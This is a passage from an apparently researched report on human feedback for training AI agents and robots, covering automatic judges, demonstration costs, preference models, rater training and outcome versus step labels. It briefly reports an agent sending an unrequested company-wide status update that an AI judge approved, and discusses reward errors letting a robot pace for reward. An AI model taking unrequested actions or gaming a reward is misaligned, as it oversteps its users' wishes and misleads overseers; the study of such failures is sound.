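An automatic judge could do some of the reviewing. On the harder part of *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 working through Codex did best of the eleven models tested, with 80.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect examples). A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. Codex is a program that lets the model choose which screenshots and action logs to open. GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents per trajectory, or about $340 for 850 trajectories, while the two main rounds of human review took 2,465 hours.

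An automatic judge is least useful early in training, when the agent still fails most of the time, because even a judge that rejects most failures can accept more failures than successes. GPT-5.5 accepted 71.8% of the correct examples and rejected 90.0% of the incorrect ones. If a judge with these rates selected training data from 1,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds one time in ten, it would keep about 72 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so more than half of the selected data would be wrong. If the agent succeeded half the time, only about 12% would be wrong.

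Real failures may be easier to catch than the incorrect examples in *AgentHorizon*, which are coherent sessions that meet a slightly different request. Real agents also crash, stall or repeat the same steps. On the easier part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 92.6%. Unrequested side effects still deserve human attention, because GPT-5.5 rejected sessions containing them and correctly named the problem only 24.1% of the time, and the other main judges did worse. Claude Opus 4.7 approved one session in which the agent sent a status update to a company-wide channel, which the user had not asked for.

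### Robot demonstrations

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that these recordings suit the robot well because they come from its own body. But each hour of data occupies both a robot and a person, and Potter believes only a fraction of it is useful for training.

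The work is slow partly because the operator can't feel what the robot touches. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, operators also have trouble judging depth, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns from those hesitant movements. The work is also repetitive. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

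Suppose the tray robot takes one minute to make a delivery, and putting the cups back and returning the robot to the kitchen takes another two. If half of the recordings are usable, 100 good demonstrations take 600 minutes, or 10 hours, of both the operator's and the robot's time. Only 100 of those minutes become training data. A faster robot would save little time, because resetting the scene takes most of it.

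These constraints help explain why robot datasets are small compared with the text used to train language models. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in 2026 that the largest openly available robot dataset was ABC-130K, apparently the 3,500-hour collection that Allshire and colleagues released.

Many companies now record people instead of robots. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang (2026) reports for CNN on workers who strap phones to their heads and film themselves cooking, cleaning or gardening. One company, Micro1, told her that about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries sent it more than 160,000 hours of video a month, which is about 45 times the length of ABC-130K. However, the video contains no robot actions, so a developer has to translate the human movements into the robot's.

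An analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis told Yang that wages for this work run from $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. The founder of Objectways, another data company, said that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. If that share is typical, a usable hour costs $10 to $40 in wages. Labelling the objects, distances and movements in the video adds to that cost, but Yang's article gives no price for it. In the *OpenCUA* project, processing added 60% to the cost of collection, but labelling video of hands and objects is different work and could easily cost more.

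Companies that sell the data supplied the figures for volume and usable share, as well as the largest estimate of demand. A Micro1 executive told Yang that robots would probably need billions of hours. At its reported rate, Micro1 would take more than 500 years to collect one billion hours, and the wages would come to at least $5 billion. Few robotics companies could plan for that much time and expense, so it matters a great deal whether they can manage with less data.

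### Ways to need less data

The evidence is uneven for each of three commonly proposed ways to reduce these figures: starting from a pretrained agent, choosing questions selectively instead of at random, and recording some of the data on cheaper equipment.

Pretraining gives a model general experience before it sees demonstrations of a particular task. Nvidia said in February 2026 that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to robot training raised success rates by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and unscrewing bottle caps, as Yang reports. If this is a relative increase, a robot that succeeded in 40% of attempts would succeed in over 60%. The result is Nvidia's own, and it shows better performance, not that fewer demonstrations are needed. At the wages above, 20,000 hours of video cost between $100,000 and $400,000, or twice that if half of the footage is unusable.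 Pretraining therefore makes most sense when many tasks or teams share a pretrained model.

A few demonstrations can also replace a lot of trial and error. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to hammer in a nail. Reinforcement learning failed when the only reward was for finishing. With extra rewards for intermediate progress, the hand learned the task in 50 hours of training, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours. The saving was in computer time, but the result suggests that a team with a good simulator may need dozens of demonstrations rather than thousands.

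The main proposal for comparisons is to ask only the most useful questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps a range of plausible reward models and picks the pair of clips whose answer should narrow that range the most. If one plausible model gives the careful tray run a 95% chance of being preferred and another gives it 5%, the rater's answer will count heavily against one of them. If both models give it 50%, the answer won't help tell them apart.

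With 60 chosen comparisons per task and a small initial set, this method and four other methods produced policies that performed as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. Yuan and colleagues had used 2,000 comparisons per task on simulated tasks from the same collection. The reduction saves less than three hours for short clips, but it would cut the viewing time for pairs of 10-minute runs from about 670 hours to 20.

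A budget shouldn't count on a saving that large. Software that knew the true reward supplied the answers, with some random noise. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of human raters instead, none of the five methods predicted them well, which the researchers attributed to differences between the raters' preferences. The policy results also don't show how much of the saving came from choosing the questions, because they include no policies trained on 60 random questions. Only one of the three selection rules the researchers tried did at least as well as random questions for all five methods. Yuan and colleagues also describe random selection as competitive in many environments. It is safer to budget for random questions, especially since choosing each question from the previous answers can bring back the waiting time seen in *RIME*.

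Cheap recording devices lower the cost of an hour of data. A phone and a head strap cost far less than a robot, and Wang and colleagues needed only software on computers that people already owned. But the saving depends on how many hours of head-camera video it takes to replace one hour of teleoperation, which can't be determined from Nvidia's result or the reported wages. A team could measure it by training one policy on 100 hours of teleoperation and others on 50 hours plus increasing amounts of video, until one of them matches the first policy's success rate. If the 50 hours of teleoperation being replaced would cost $5,000 and usable video costs $40 an hour, the video saves money only if fewer than 125 hours are enough.

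## Asking people to compare trajectories

The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that people choose between clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also respond to the situations in which a clip starts and ends.

Their example uses two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out close to crashing but is only scraped. Only the second clip includes a penalty, a small one for the scrape, so the first has the higher partial return, although most people would surely prefer the second.

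Knox and colleagues propose a different quantity, regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V\*(s) for the return that a perfect agent would still collect from situation s. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Suppose reaching the destination is worth 50, a scrape −5 and a crash −100. The car in the first clip starts in safety and ends where it can no longer stop. In the second clip, a scrape is the best possible outcome at the start, and the car ends in safety.

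| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the start | 50 | 45 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the end | −100 | 50 |
| Regret | 150 | 0 |

The escape has no regret, because the driver could not have done better from that start.

When outcomes depend partly on luck, regret uses the average result of each action instead of what happened. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but still has positive regret, because the purchase was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on the training and questions they are given.

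### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two quantities on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online tasks. The task was to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rewards as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The team removed people who did poorly on comprehension questions or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

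The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate both quantities for every clip and see which better predicted people's answers. Giving each answer a 50% chance produces an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Partial return therefore gave a typical answer a 54% chance and regret gave it 57%. Regret did better, but both left most of the variation unexplained. In a more direct test, using pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

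The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. But the team had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that batch the model did worse than driving at random.

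### When the reward model learns advantages

Most training methods still assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what such a method learns if people actually choose by regret. The regret of a clip is also a sum over its steps, so the method still finds step scores that fit the answers. However, each score is now an estimate of the advantage,

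$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where Q\*(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly afterwards. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. For the tray robot, a step towards the table scores 0. A step away scores −0.2, because it costs 0.1 and the robot must spend another 0.1 undoing it. Spilling a cup scores −20.

If these scores are exact, using them as a reward does no harm. No policy can collect more than zero, and a policy collects zero only by taking a best action at every step, which the true reward also favours. Training may go faster, since the robot finds out about a mistake at once instead of when it reaches the table.

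The scores are never exact, and comparing clips of equal length can't reveal an error that adds the same amount to every step. Adding 0.15 to each step raises the score of every 20-step clip by 3, so the predicted choices stay the same. But a step away from the table followed by a step back now earns 0.1 in total. If nothing limits the length of a run, the robot can collect reward forever by pacing back and forth, without ever delivering the tray.

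Subtracting 0.15 from every step causes the opposite problem. Suppose the careful run of 200 steps is the best possible, so its true advantages add up to zero, while those of the hurried run add up to −10. With the error, the careful run scores −30 and the hurried run scores −10 − 15 = −25, so the robot now rushes and spills a cup.

Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 training runs on small grids, with simulated answers that followed regret. They compared agents trained on the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each situation. Performance was the same in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was as the theory predicts. Agents that could earn reward by going in circles did so, which hurt in tasks with a goal to reach and helped in tasks where it was better never to finish. This may explain why training on partial return works as often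 as it does, but it is weak reassurance for a particular project because the direction of the error is a matter of chance.

Teams can reduce the error by extending the clips past the end of a task with steps that each have a reward of zero. In the experiments, this moved the best scores closer to zero but not all the way. Christiano and colleagues (2017) made every run the same length, which also removes the incentive to finish early or late. A third option is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the highest-scoring action, but that is right only if people choose by regret. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual training of chatbots already comes close to this option, since it treats each reply as a single step and is meant to find the highest-scoring one.

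### What raters expect to happen next

The regret model requires raters to know what perfect behaviour would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that requirement. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus the rater's own estimate, correct or not, of the return that will follow.

In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. A rater who thinks the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge prefers the step to the left because it looks like a shortcut. If the edges don't connect and the learning algorithm assumes the rater knows this, it has to infer that the rater wants something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead fit two functions to the choices, one for the reward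 and one for the rater's expectations. The expectations function then captures the mistake about the grid, and the agent trains only on the reward function.

They prove that this separation works if some reward expresses what the person wants in the long run and the person judges each clip by imagining a consistent way for events to continue. Any pair of functions that reproduces all of the person's choices then contains a reward that matches those long-run wishes. The method also recovers a suitable reward from people who choose by partial return. The proof concerns choices between all possible clips, but a real project has to learn both functions from a limited number of answers.

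Bootstrapped return and regret can rank two clips differently when the clips start in different situations. Suppose one chess player is a queen ahead and carelessly loses a pawn, while another plays perfectly from a lost position. The second clip has less regret, but the first has the higher bootstrapped return because its player still has better prospects. A team can avoid this ambiguity by starting both clips in the same situation, because their starting values are then equal and don't affect the choice.

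Dandekar and colleagues also change the regret model, replacing the perfect agent with the agent the rater imagines. Their study used 15 pairs of simulated driving clips in which the car always drove legally. One clip in each pair was faster but left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after attention checks.

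People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the more cautious average about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so it doesn't show how much the videos affected hesitant answers.

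Raters with accurate beliefs about how much control an agent has don't always produce the best agent. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents on feedback from simulated raters in a grid with cliffs, and made the agents choose some moves at random. When half of the moves were random, the average return was −7.4 if the raters knew this and −8.5 if they assumed the agent had perfect control. When a tenth were random, the average return was 1.5 if the raters knew this and 3.1 if they assumed perfect control.

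Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters recordings of the current agent between rounds of questions. This would keep their beliefs up to date, but early in training the agent is much clumsier than it will be at the end. Raters may favour more caution than the finished agent needs, unless the team also tells them how much improvement to expect.

### Choosing the length of a clip

The dispute over partial return and regret doesn't matter if both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no luck, because nothing remains to be estimated and both quantities rank the clips the same way. Complete runs are therefore the clearest thing to show, but they are slow to watch, and long ones may strain a rater's memory and concentration.

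A comparison of long clips also combines several merits and faults in one verdict. Suppose one tray run is smooth but spills a cup at the door, while another is jerky throughout and spills nothing. If a rater prefers the second, the reward model needs many other comparisons to learn that the spill was the reason. If the clips showed only the doorway, the rater would answer a narrower question, and the answer would be easier to interpret.

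Short clips can hide consequences even from raters who never make a mistake. Suppose the tray robot can drop the tray at once, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the run, or take two more steps to finish. If each step gives −4, finishing totals −8 and the robot should finish. If each step gives −6, finishing totals −12 and the robot should drop the tray. A rater who sees one-step clips and chooses by partial return will prefer a step to a drop in both cases. Knox and colleagues prove that such tasks exist for every fixed clip length. Two-step clips would settle this example, but a three-step route could cause the same problem.

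The proof applies to raters who always pick the clip with the higher sum. If they chose less consistently when the sums were close, the pattern of their answers could reveal whether the penalty for a step is 4 or 6, but few teams would want to depend on that. It is safer to end each clip after its consequences have played out, for example once the car has hit the wall or driven clear of it, than to make all clips the same length. The learning algorithm must then allow for clips of different lengths, since many methods assume equal ones.

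### Clips that are hard to tell apart

Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers become less reliable as the difference in return between two clips shrinks. With β = 10, a rater has a 73% chance of picking the better tray run when the returns differ by 10, but only a 55% chance when they differ by 2. For the majority to have a 95% chance of being right, a team would need 11 independent answers for the gap of 10 and about 270 for the gap of 2. Real people may be more or less reliable than the model predicts, but collecting more answers is an inefficient way to settle close comparisons.

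*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference discriminability" for how easily a person can judge which of two runs is closer to what they want. It can be low even when the runs look different. If a four-legged robot stumbles in one run and drags its feet in the other, a rater may see the difference clearly and still have no preference.

Ordinary training tends to produce pairs of similar clips because each new policy is a small adjustment of the one before, so raters see less and less difference between them. Some methods for selecting questions can make this worse, because they pick pairs for which the reward model predicts a choice close to 50:50. That prediction may mean that the model has something to learn, or that the two clips are about equally good. Zhou and Biyik use several reward models, which is one way to distinguish these cases.

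Kadokawa and colleagues instead train a new policy from scratch every time they update the reward model, and ask people to compare runs from different policies. A second network learns from past "can't tell" answers to predict which pairs people can judge. The researchers report that their method needed fewer questions than earlier methods to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and they also applied the resulting policies to a real robot.

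The method has two drawbacks. It trains a new policy for every ten questions, which is practical only with a fast simulator. It also rewards each policy for being easy to tell apart from earlier ones, which the robot's owner never requested, and weights this reward at 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the reward learned from people.

### Simulated and real raters

Many studies test a learning method with a simulated rater that picks the clip with the higher partial return under the true reward, sometimes with random errors. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but the rater's answers come from the same formula that the method assumes, so the tests can't show how well the method works when that formula is wrong.

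People's actual answers fit the formula poorly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of people who had no special training with the rule "always pick the higher partial return". Across four control groups, the rule matched between 49% and 60% of the answers. These people had passed a test on the rewards, so ignorance of the task doesn't explain the mismatch. The figures would probably be higher in tasks where the clip with the higher sum of rewards is more often the one with the better decisions.

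Adding random errors to a simulated rater's answers doesn't reproduce this mismatch. If the rater is wrong 10% of the time, the errors largely cancel out as answers accumulate. But if real raters consistently prefer the car that escapes with a scrape, collecting more answers only reinforces the error in a method based on partial return. The method may learn that scraping a wall is good, or that driving near one is as bad as crashing. Simulated raters also differ from real ones in that they can usually rank near-identical clips, and their standards don't shift after a clip of a crash.

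Results from simulated raters therefore show what a method could achieve if people behaved as the method assumes. This includes results from studies based on regret, such as the 2023 paper's 1,080 runs. A team could estimate how far its own raters depart from the assumption by keeping a small set of their real comparisons out of training and checking the assumption against them.

### Training people to answer as the model assumes

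Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring the answers closer to the model. They used the same kind of delivery game and tested three changes:

1. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. Between 39 and 43 people took part per group.
2. They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with 10 people per group. Participants practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on 12 of them.
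3. They changed only the question, with 9 people per group. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The others asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" or "reflects better decision-making".

In another experiment, they taught people the rule in the delivery game, then collected comparisons in a space game with different rewards. The table shows the share of answers that matched each rule.

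| Change | Rule | Control group | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Taught the rule | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught the rule in another game | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Taught the rule in another game | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
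| Changed the question | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed the question | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the partial return or regret requires the true reward, so a real project can't do it. Teaching people about partial return had a large effect on their answers. Teaching them about regret had a smaller effect, as their answers already matched it fairly closely. In the new game, teaching didn't change how well answers matched regret, perhaps because the participants were tired. The regret group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group did, and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity they had been taught. Changing the question moved answers towards partial return but not towards regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the match with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% when the question asked about decision-making, though a difference of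 that size could be chance.

The teaching groups also received a different final question. People taught partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far", so the 75.5% partly measures how well they could add. The groups were also small, and the statistical tests treated several hundred answers from 10 people as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

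A closer match did not always produce a better reward model. Teaching people regret led to near-optimal driving more often, as did both changes to the question in the ordinary game. Teaching them partial return and then collecting their answers in the same game made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness that lets a constant added to the reward at every step go unnoticed. In the space game, teaching either rule helped.

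One objection is that this kind of training changes people's answers when it should change the model. A survey after the delivery experiment partly supports this objection. People rated how much they agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for people taught regret and 4.2 for people taught partial return, so many in the second group had been giving answers they did not fully endorse.

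Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that training doesn't change people's goals, only how they turn those goals into answers. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A rater can report that the car heading for the wall has lost nothing so far without approving of the crash. If other clips show the crash and the algorithm interprets every answer by the same rule, it can still learn that crashing is bad.

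The reply is less convincing outside a game, because real raters have no list of dollar amounts to add up. To follow the partial-return rule, they would have to decide how many seconds a spilled cup is worth. If they could do that reliably, the team could write the reward down and would not need comparisons. Asking which trajectory shows better decisions is closer to how people judge anyway, but there is little evidence that the wording itself helps, so a team should try it on a few raters first.

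Changing the model makes the computation harder. To calculate regret, an algorithm needs the best possible return from each situation, and that return changes every time the algorithm adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that they tested on small grids with simple rewards. Contrastive preference learning, which Dandekar and colleagues used in their simulations, avoids the calculation by fitting a policy directly to the comparisons. It still assumes that people choose by regret, so its results depend on raters recognising good decisions.

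## Finding which steps made a trajectory good or bad

Suppose a rater watches the hurried tray run and calls it a failure. This is an outcome label, which applies to the whole run. A step label applies to a single step, such as the one in which the cup tipped over. Projects often collect only outcome labels because they are cheaper, so the learning algorithm has to infer which of the 100 steps caused the failure.

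Each outcome label contains little information, which a team can make up for by collecting more labels. Each label also applies to the whole trajectory, so the algorithm has to divide the credit or blame among the steps. This credit assignment problem remains even when raters give every trajectory an exact numerical score.

### How much one answer can tell

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, and no two-way answer can carry more. Suppose exactly one of 100 steps is faulty and all are equally suspect. An answer can at best halve the number of suspects, so six answers can distinguish only 64 cases and it takes at least seven to name the step:

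$$2^6 = 64 < 100 \le 128 = 2^7$$

Seven is enough only if the team can ask questions such as "Was the fault in the first 50 steps?" and always gets the right answer. If answers are right 73% of the time, as in the earlier tray comparison, each provides about 0.16 bits, and identifying the step reliably takes at least 42 answers on average. Asking which of two whole runs is better is also much less useful than asking a question that splits the possible steps in half.

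A pass-or-fail label carries even less information when one verdict is much more common than the other. If an agent fails 95% of the time, a label carries 0.29 bits on average, and a "fail" label carries only 0.07. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about hard mathematics problems, where most machine-written solutions contain an error somewhere. A rater who identifies the faulty step out of 100 provides up to 6.6 bits.

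### Isolating the effect of one step

Suppose the owner of the tray robot wants to know whether slowing down at the kitchen door helps. The robot slows down there in half of its runs, chosen at random. The score of every step also varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of σ. If someone scores the door step directly in n runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

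$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If the rater scores only whole runs, each total includes the chance variation of all H steps. When these variations are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2H\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Whole-run scores therefore need H times as many runs for the same precision. With σ = 1 and 200 steps, a standard error of half a point takes 8 runs of each kind with door scores and 1,600 with whole-run scores.

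This calculation assumes that every step varies independently and by a similar amount, that slowing down doesn't affect later steps, and that the team only compares averages. Whole-run scores are almost as good as door scores if nearly all of the variation comes from the door. They do worse than calculated if a heavy tray makes every step worse at once, because the variance of the total can then grow with H². Software with a record of the robot's other actions can do better by subtracting their expected effect.

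Step labels also look less efficient if the team counts labels instead of runs. Scoring every step in 8 runs of 200 steps each takes 1,600 labels, as many as scoring 1,600 whole runs. Step labels reduce the work most when someone already knows which step to ask about, or when a rater who is already watching the run can point to the fault.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied agents that learn only the total reward of each attempt but have a record of their actions. Each run then works like an equation. Let d, s and c be the unknown rewards for a delivery, a step and a spilled cup, and suppose three runs give

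$$d + 200s = 80, \qquad d + 300s = 70, \qquad d + 100s + c = 70$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives s = −0.1, so d = 100 and c = −20, which are the tray rewards from the start. When the totals are noisy, the algorithm uses more runs and searches for the rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals.

A real task has an unknown reward for every action in every situation, or S × A unknowns for S situations and A actions. If the agent already knows how its actions change the situation, Efroni and colleagues prove that its average shortfall after K attempts, compared with the best policy, is at most about

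$$\frac{SAH}{\sqrt{K}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves this bound. The algorithm that achieves it is impractical to run, and a practical version has a bound larger by a factor of √(SA). Bounds that grow with the number of situations are useful for small grids but not for a robot that sees through a camera.

Totals can separate the effects of two actions only if some runs include one action without the other. If the robot slowed down at the table and at the door in exactly the same runs, the totals show only the combined effect. An agent that is still learning can try slowing down at just one of them, but a team with a fixed set of recordings can't.

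### What fixed recordings must contain

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much worse a fixed dataset becomes if it contains only totals. Their method fits step rewards to the totals in half of the recordings and uses them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then train on that half. The added error is at most proportional to

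$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where n is the number of runs and C measures coverage. (The full bound also grows slowly with the number of reward functions under consideration.) C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the recordings contain that action in that situation.

This definition is based on single steps, so C can be small even when the recordings almost never contain the new policy's complete sequence of choices. Suppose the recorded robot picked the left or right side of a corridor at random at each of 20 points, and the new policy always keeps left. If the situation at each point doesn't depend on earlier choices, each left choice appears in half of the recordings, so C is 2. But all 20 left choices appear together in only about one run in a million. Earlier analyses could require coverage of complete sequences. Jia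 and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough, and that under this condition outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to a polynomial factor in H. They suggest that any gap between the two kinds of labels in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

A polynomial factor can still mean many more runs. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) calculates the factor for runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With good coverage, finding a policy whose return is within ε of the best takes on the order of H⁴/ε² runs when each run has only a total, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The known minimum with step labels is on the order of H³/ε². If methods with step labels can reach that minimum, using totals multiplies the number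 of runs needed by a factor of H, or roughly 100 for 100 steps, which is the same factor as in the door calculation. In the paper's worst case, the robot moves deterministically and has only two actions at each step, so the difficulty comes from adding the rewards together.

Comparisons between runs keep the same dependence on H, up to constants that depend on how noisy people's choices are. Those constants can be large because, when returns differ widely, almost everyone prefers the same run, and their answers show little about the size of the difference. The result also assumes that people choose by total reward, which the delivery-game experiments give good reason to doubt.

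### When one mistake ruins the run

Many tasks fail if any step fails. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps per run, but it completes only 37% of its runs without an error. Training it on the sum of its step scores would reward a failed run with 99 correct steps almost as much as a successful run.

Ren and Xie prove that such goals can be practically impossible to learn from outcome labels. For example, a lock might have 20 two-way switches and open only if all of them are set correctly. If the recorded agent set the switches at random, it opened the lock in about one run in a million, and from any other run a learner can tell only that at least one switch was wrong. Their bound implies that for 20 steps, a learner may need more than 260,000 runs to get even modestly close to the best policy, and each further step doubles that number. If each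 switch were labeled right or wrong, one run would reveal the whole combination.

Outcome labels are much more useful for an agent that already succeeds fairly often. If it gets each of the 20 steps right 97% of the time, more than half of its runs succeed, and it can learn what to do from those runs. This is one reason to start with demonstrations or a pretrained model before using outcome labels.

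### When later steps hide earlier ones

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a harsher conclusion about tasks in which each step blurs the effects of the ones before. Suppose the tray is either steady or wobbling, and at each step it has a 5% chance of switching from one to the other. A wobble at the start of the run says little about whether the tray will be wobbling at the end. Emadi measures this with a number η, the largest share of a statistical difference that can survive one step. For the tray,

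$$\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$$

After 20 steps, 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5%, of the original difference remains. Detecting the original difference from final results takes about 68 times as many runs as detecting an equally large difference at the end.

For a budget of n final results, this leads to a critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which a team can still judge a step:

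$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Here Δ² measures how much difference a good or bad step makes when it is taken. With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η = 0.9 but only 32 if η = 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds about seven steps in the first case and two in the second. Checking the work partway through is more effective than adding results because it gives the learner a nearby result to learn from. If every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks work best for the step that is hardest to judge.

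The result is less discouraging than it looks if only the final outcome matters. An early wobble does little harm once its effect has faded, so a robot loses little by never learning to avoid it. Early steps still need their own labels if they matter for other reasons, such as when an agent emails the wrong customer and then finishes the task. A spilled cup also stays spilled, so its effect on the final outcome fades much less than a wobble's.

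Emadi's lower bound also counts only the information in the final results, but the recordings contain more. A learner could use the last steps to estimate how much a wobble lowers the chance of success, use the other steps to estimate how long wobbles last, and combine the two estimates. Analyses such as Jia and colleagues' allow a learner to use the recorded situations this way, and they assume good coverage. Emadi places the lower bound outside that theory because coverage in its setting becomes exponentially worse as runs grow longer.

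| Result | What the learner uses | Main condition | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Totals and recorded actions, while still trying new actions | Few situations and actions | Polynomial in H |
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed recordings with totals | Recordings cover each step the new policy takes | At most a polynomial factor more than with step labels |
| Ren and Xie, summed rewards | The same | The same | About H times the minimum with step labels |
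| Ren and Xie, every step must succeed | Fixed recordings with pass-or-fail labels | The same | Can double with each step |
| Emadi | Final pass-or-fail results | Each step blurs earlier differences | Exponential in the distance from the end |

### Making step labels by running the agent again

If a program can check the outcome, a team can label steps without human judgments. The team restarts the agent many times from just before and just after a step, then compares the success rates. The difference estimates the step's advantage, which reward models may also learn when people choose between trajectories by regret.

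Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any policy can serve as a reward for each step without changing which policy is best. Using the success rate itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the success rate starts at 60%. After each of three steps, it is 90%, 90% and 80% on the first route, and 50%, 50% and 100% on the second. Adding up the rates favours the first route, by 2.6 to 2.0, although the second always succeeds. Adding up the changes in the rate, which are the advantages here, correctly favours the second route, by 0.4 to 0.2.

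This works only where the team can restore an earlier situation, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a real kitchen. Additional restarts also have diminishing returns if their results are correlated. Emadi shows that if the correlation between any two results is 0.1, no number of restarts gives more information than 10 independent ones.

### Experiments on mathematics

The first thorough comparison of outcome labels and step labels used school arithmetic. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to imitate human solutions, then had it write 96 solutions to each problem. Reward models trained on one kind of label or the other helped pick one solution. The outcome labels came from checking the final answer, and people supplied the step labels by marking the first major mistake.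 The researchers counted wrong answers and also how many of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning. For example, one model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still calculated the right number of face masks.

| Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on outcome labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
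| Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Step labels made almost no difference here. The reward model trained on outcome labels had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than calculating the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to the right answer. In other tasks, such as raising a user's satisfaction rating, bad behaviour may improve the outcome.

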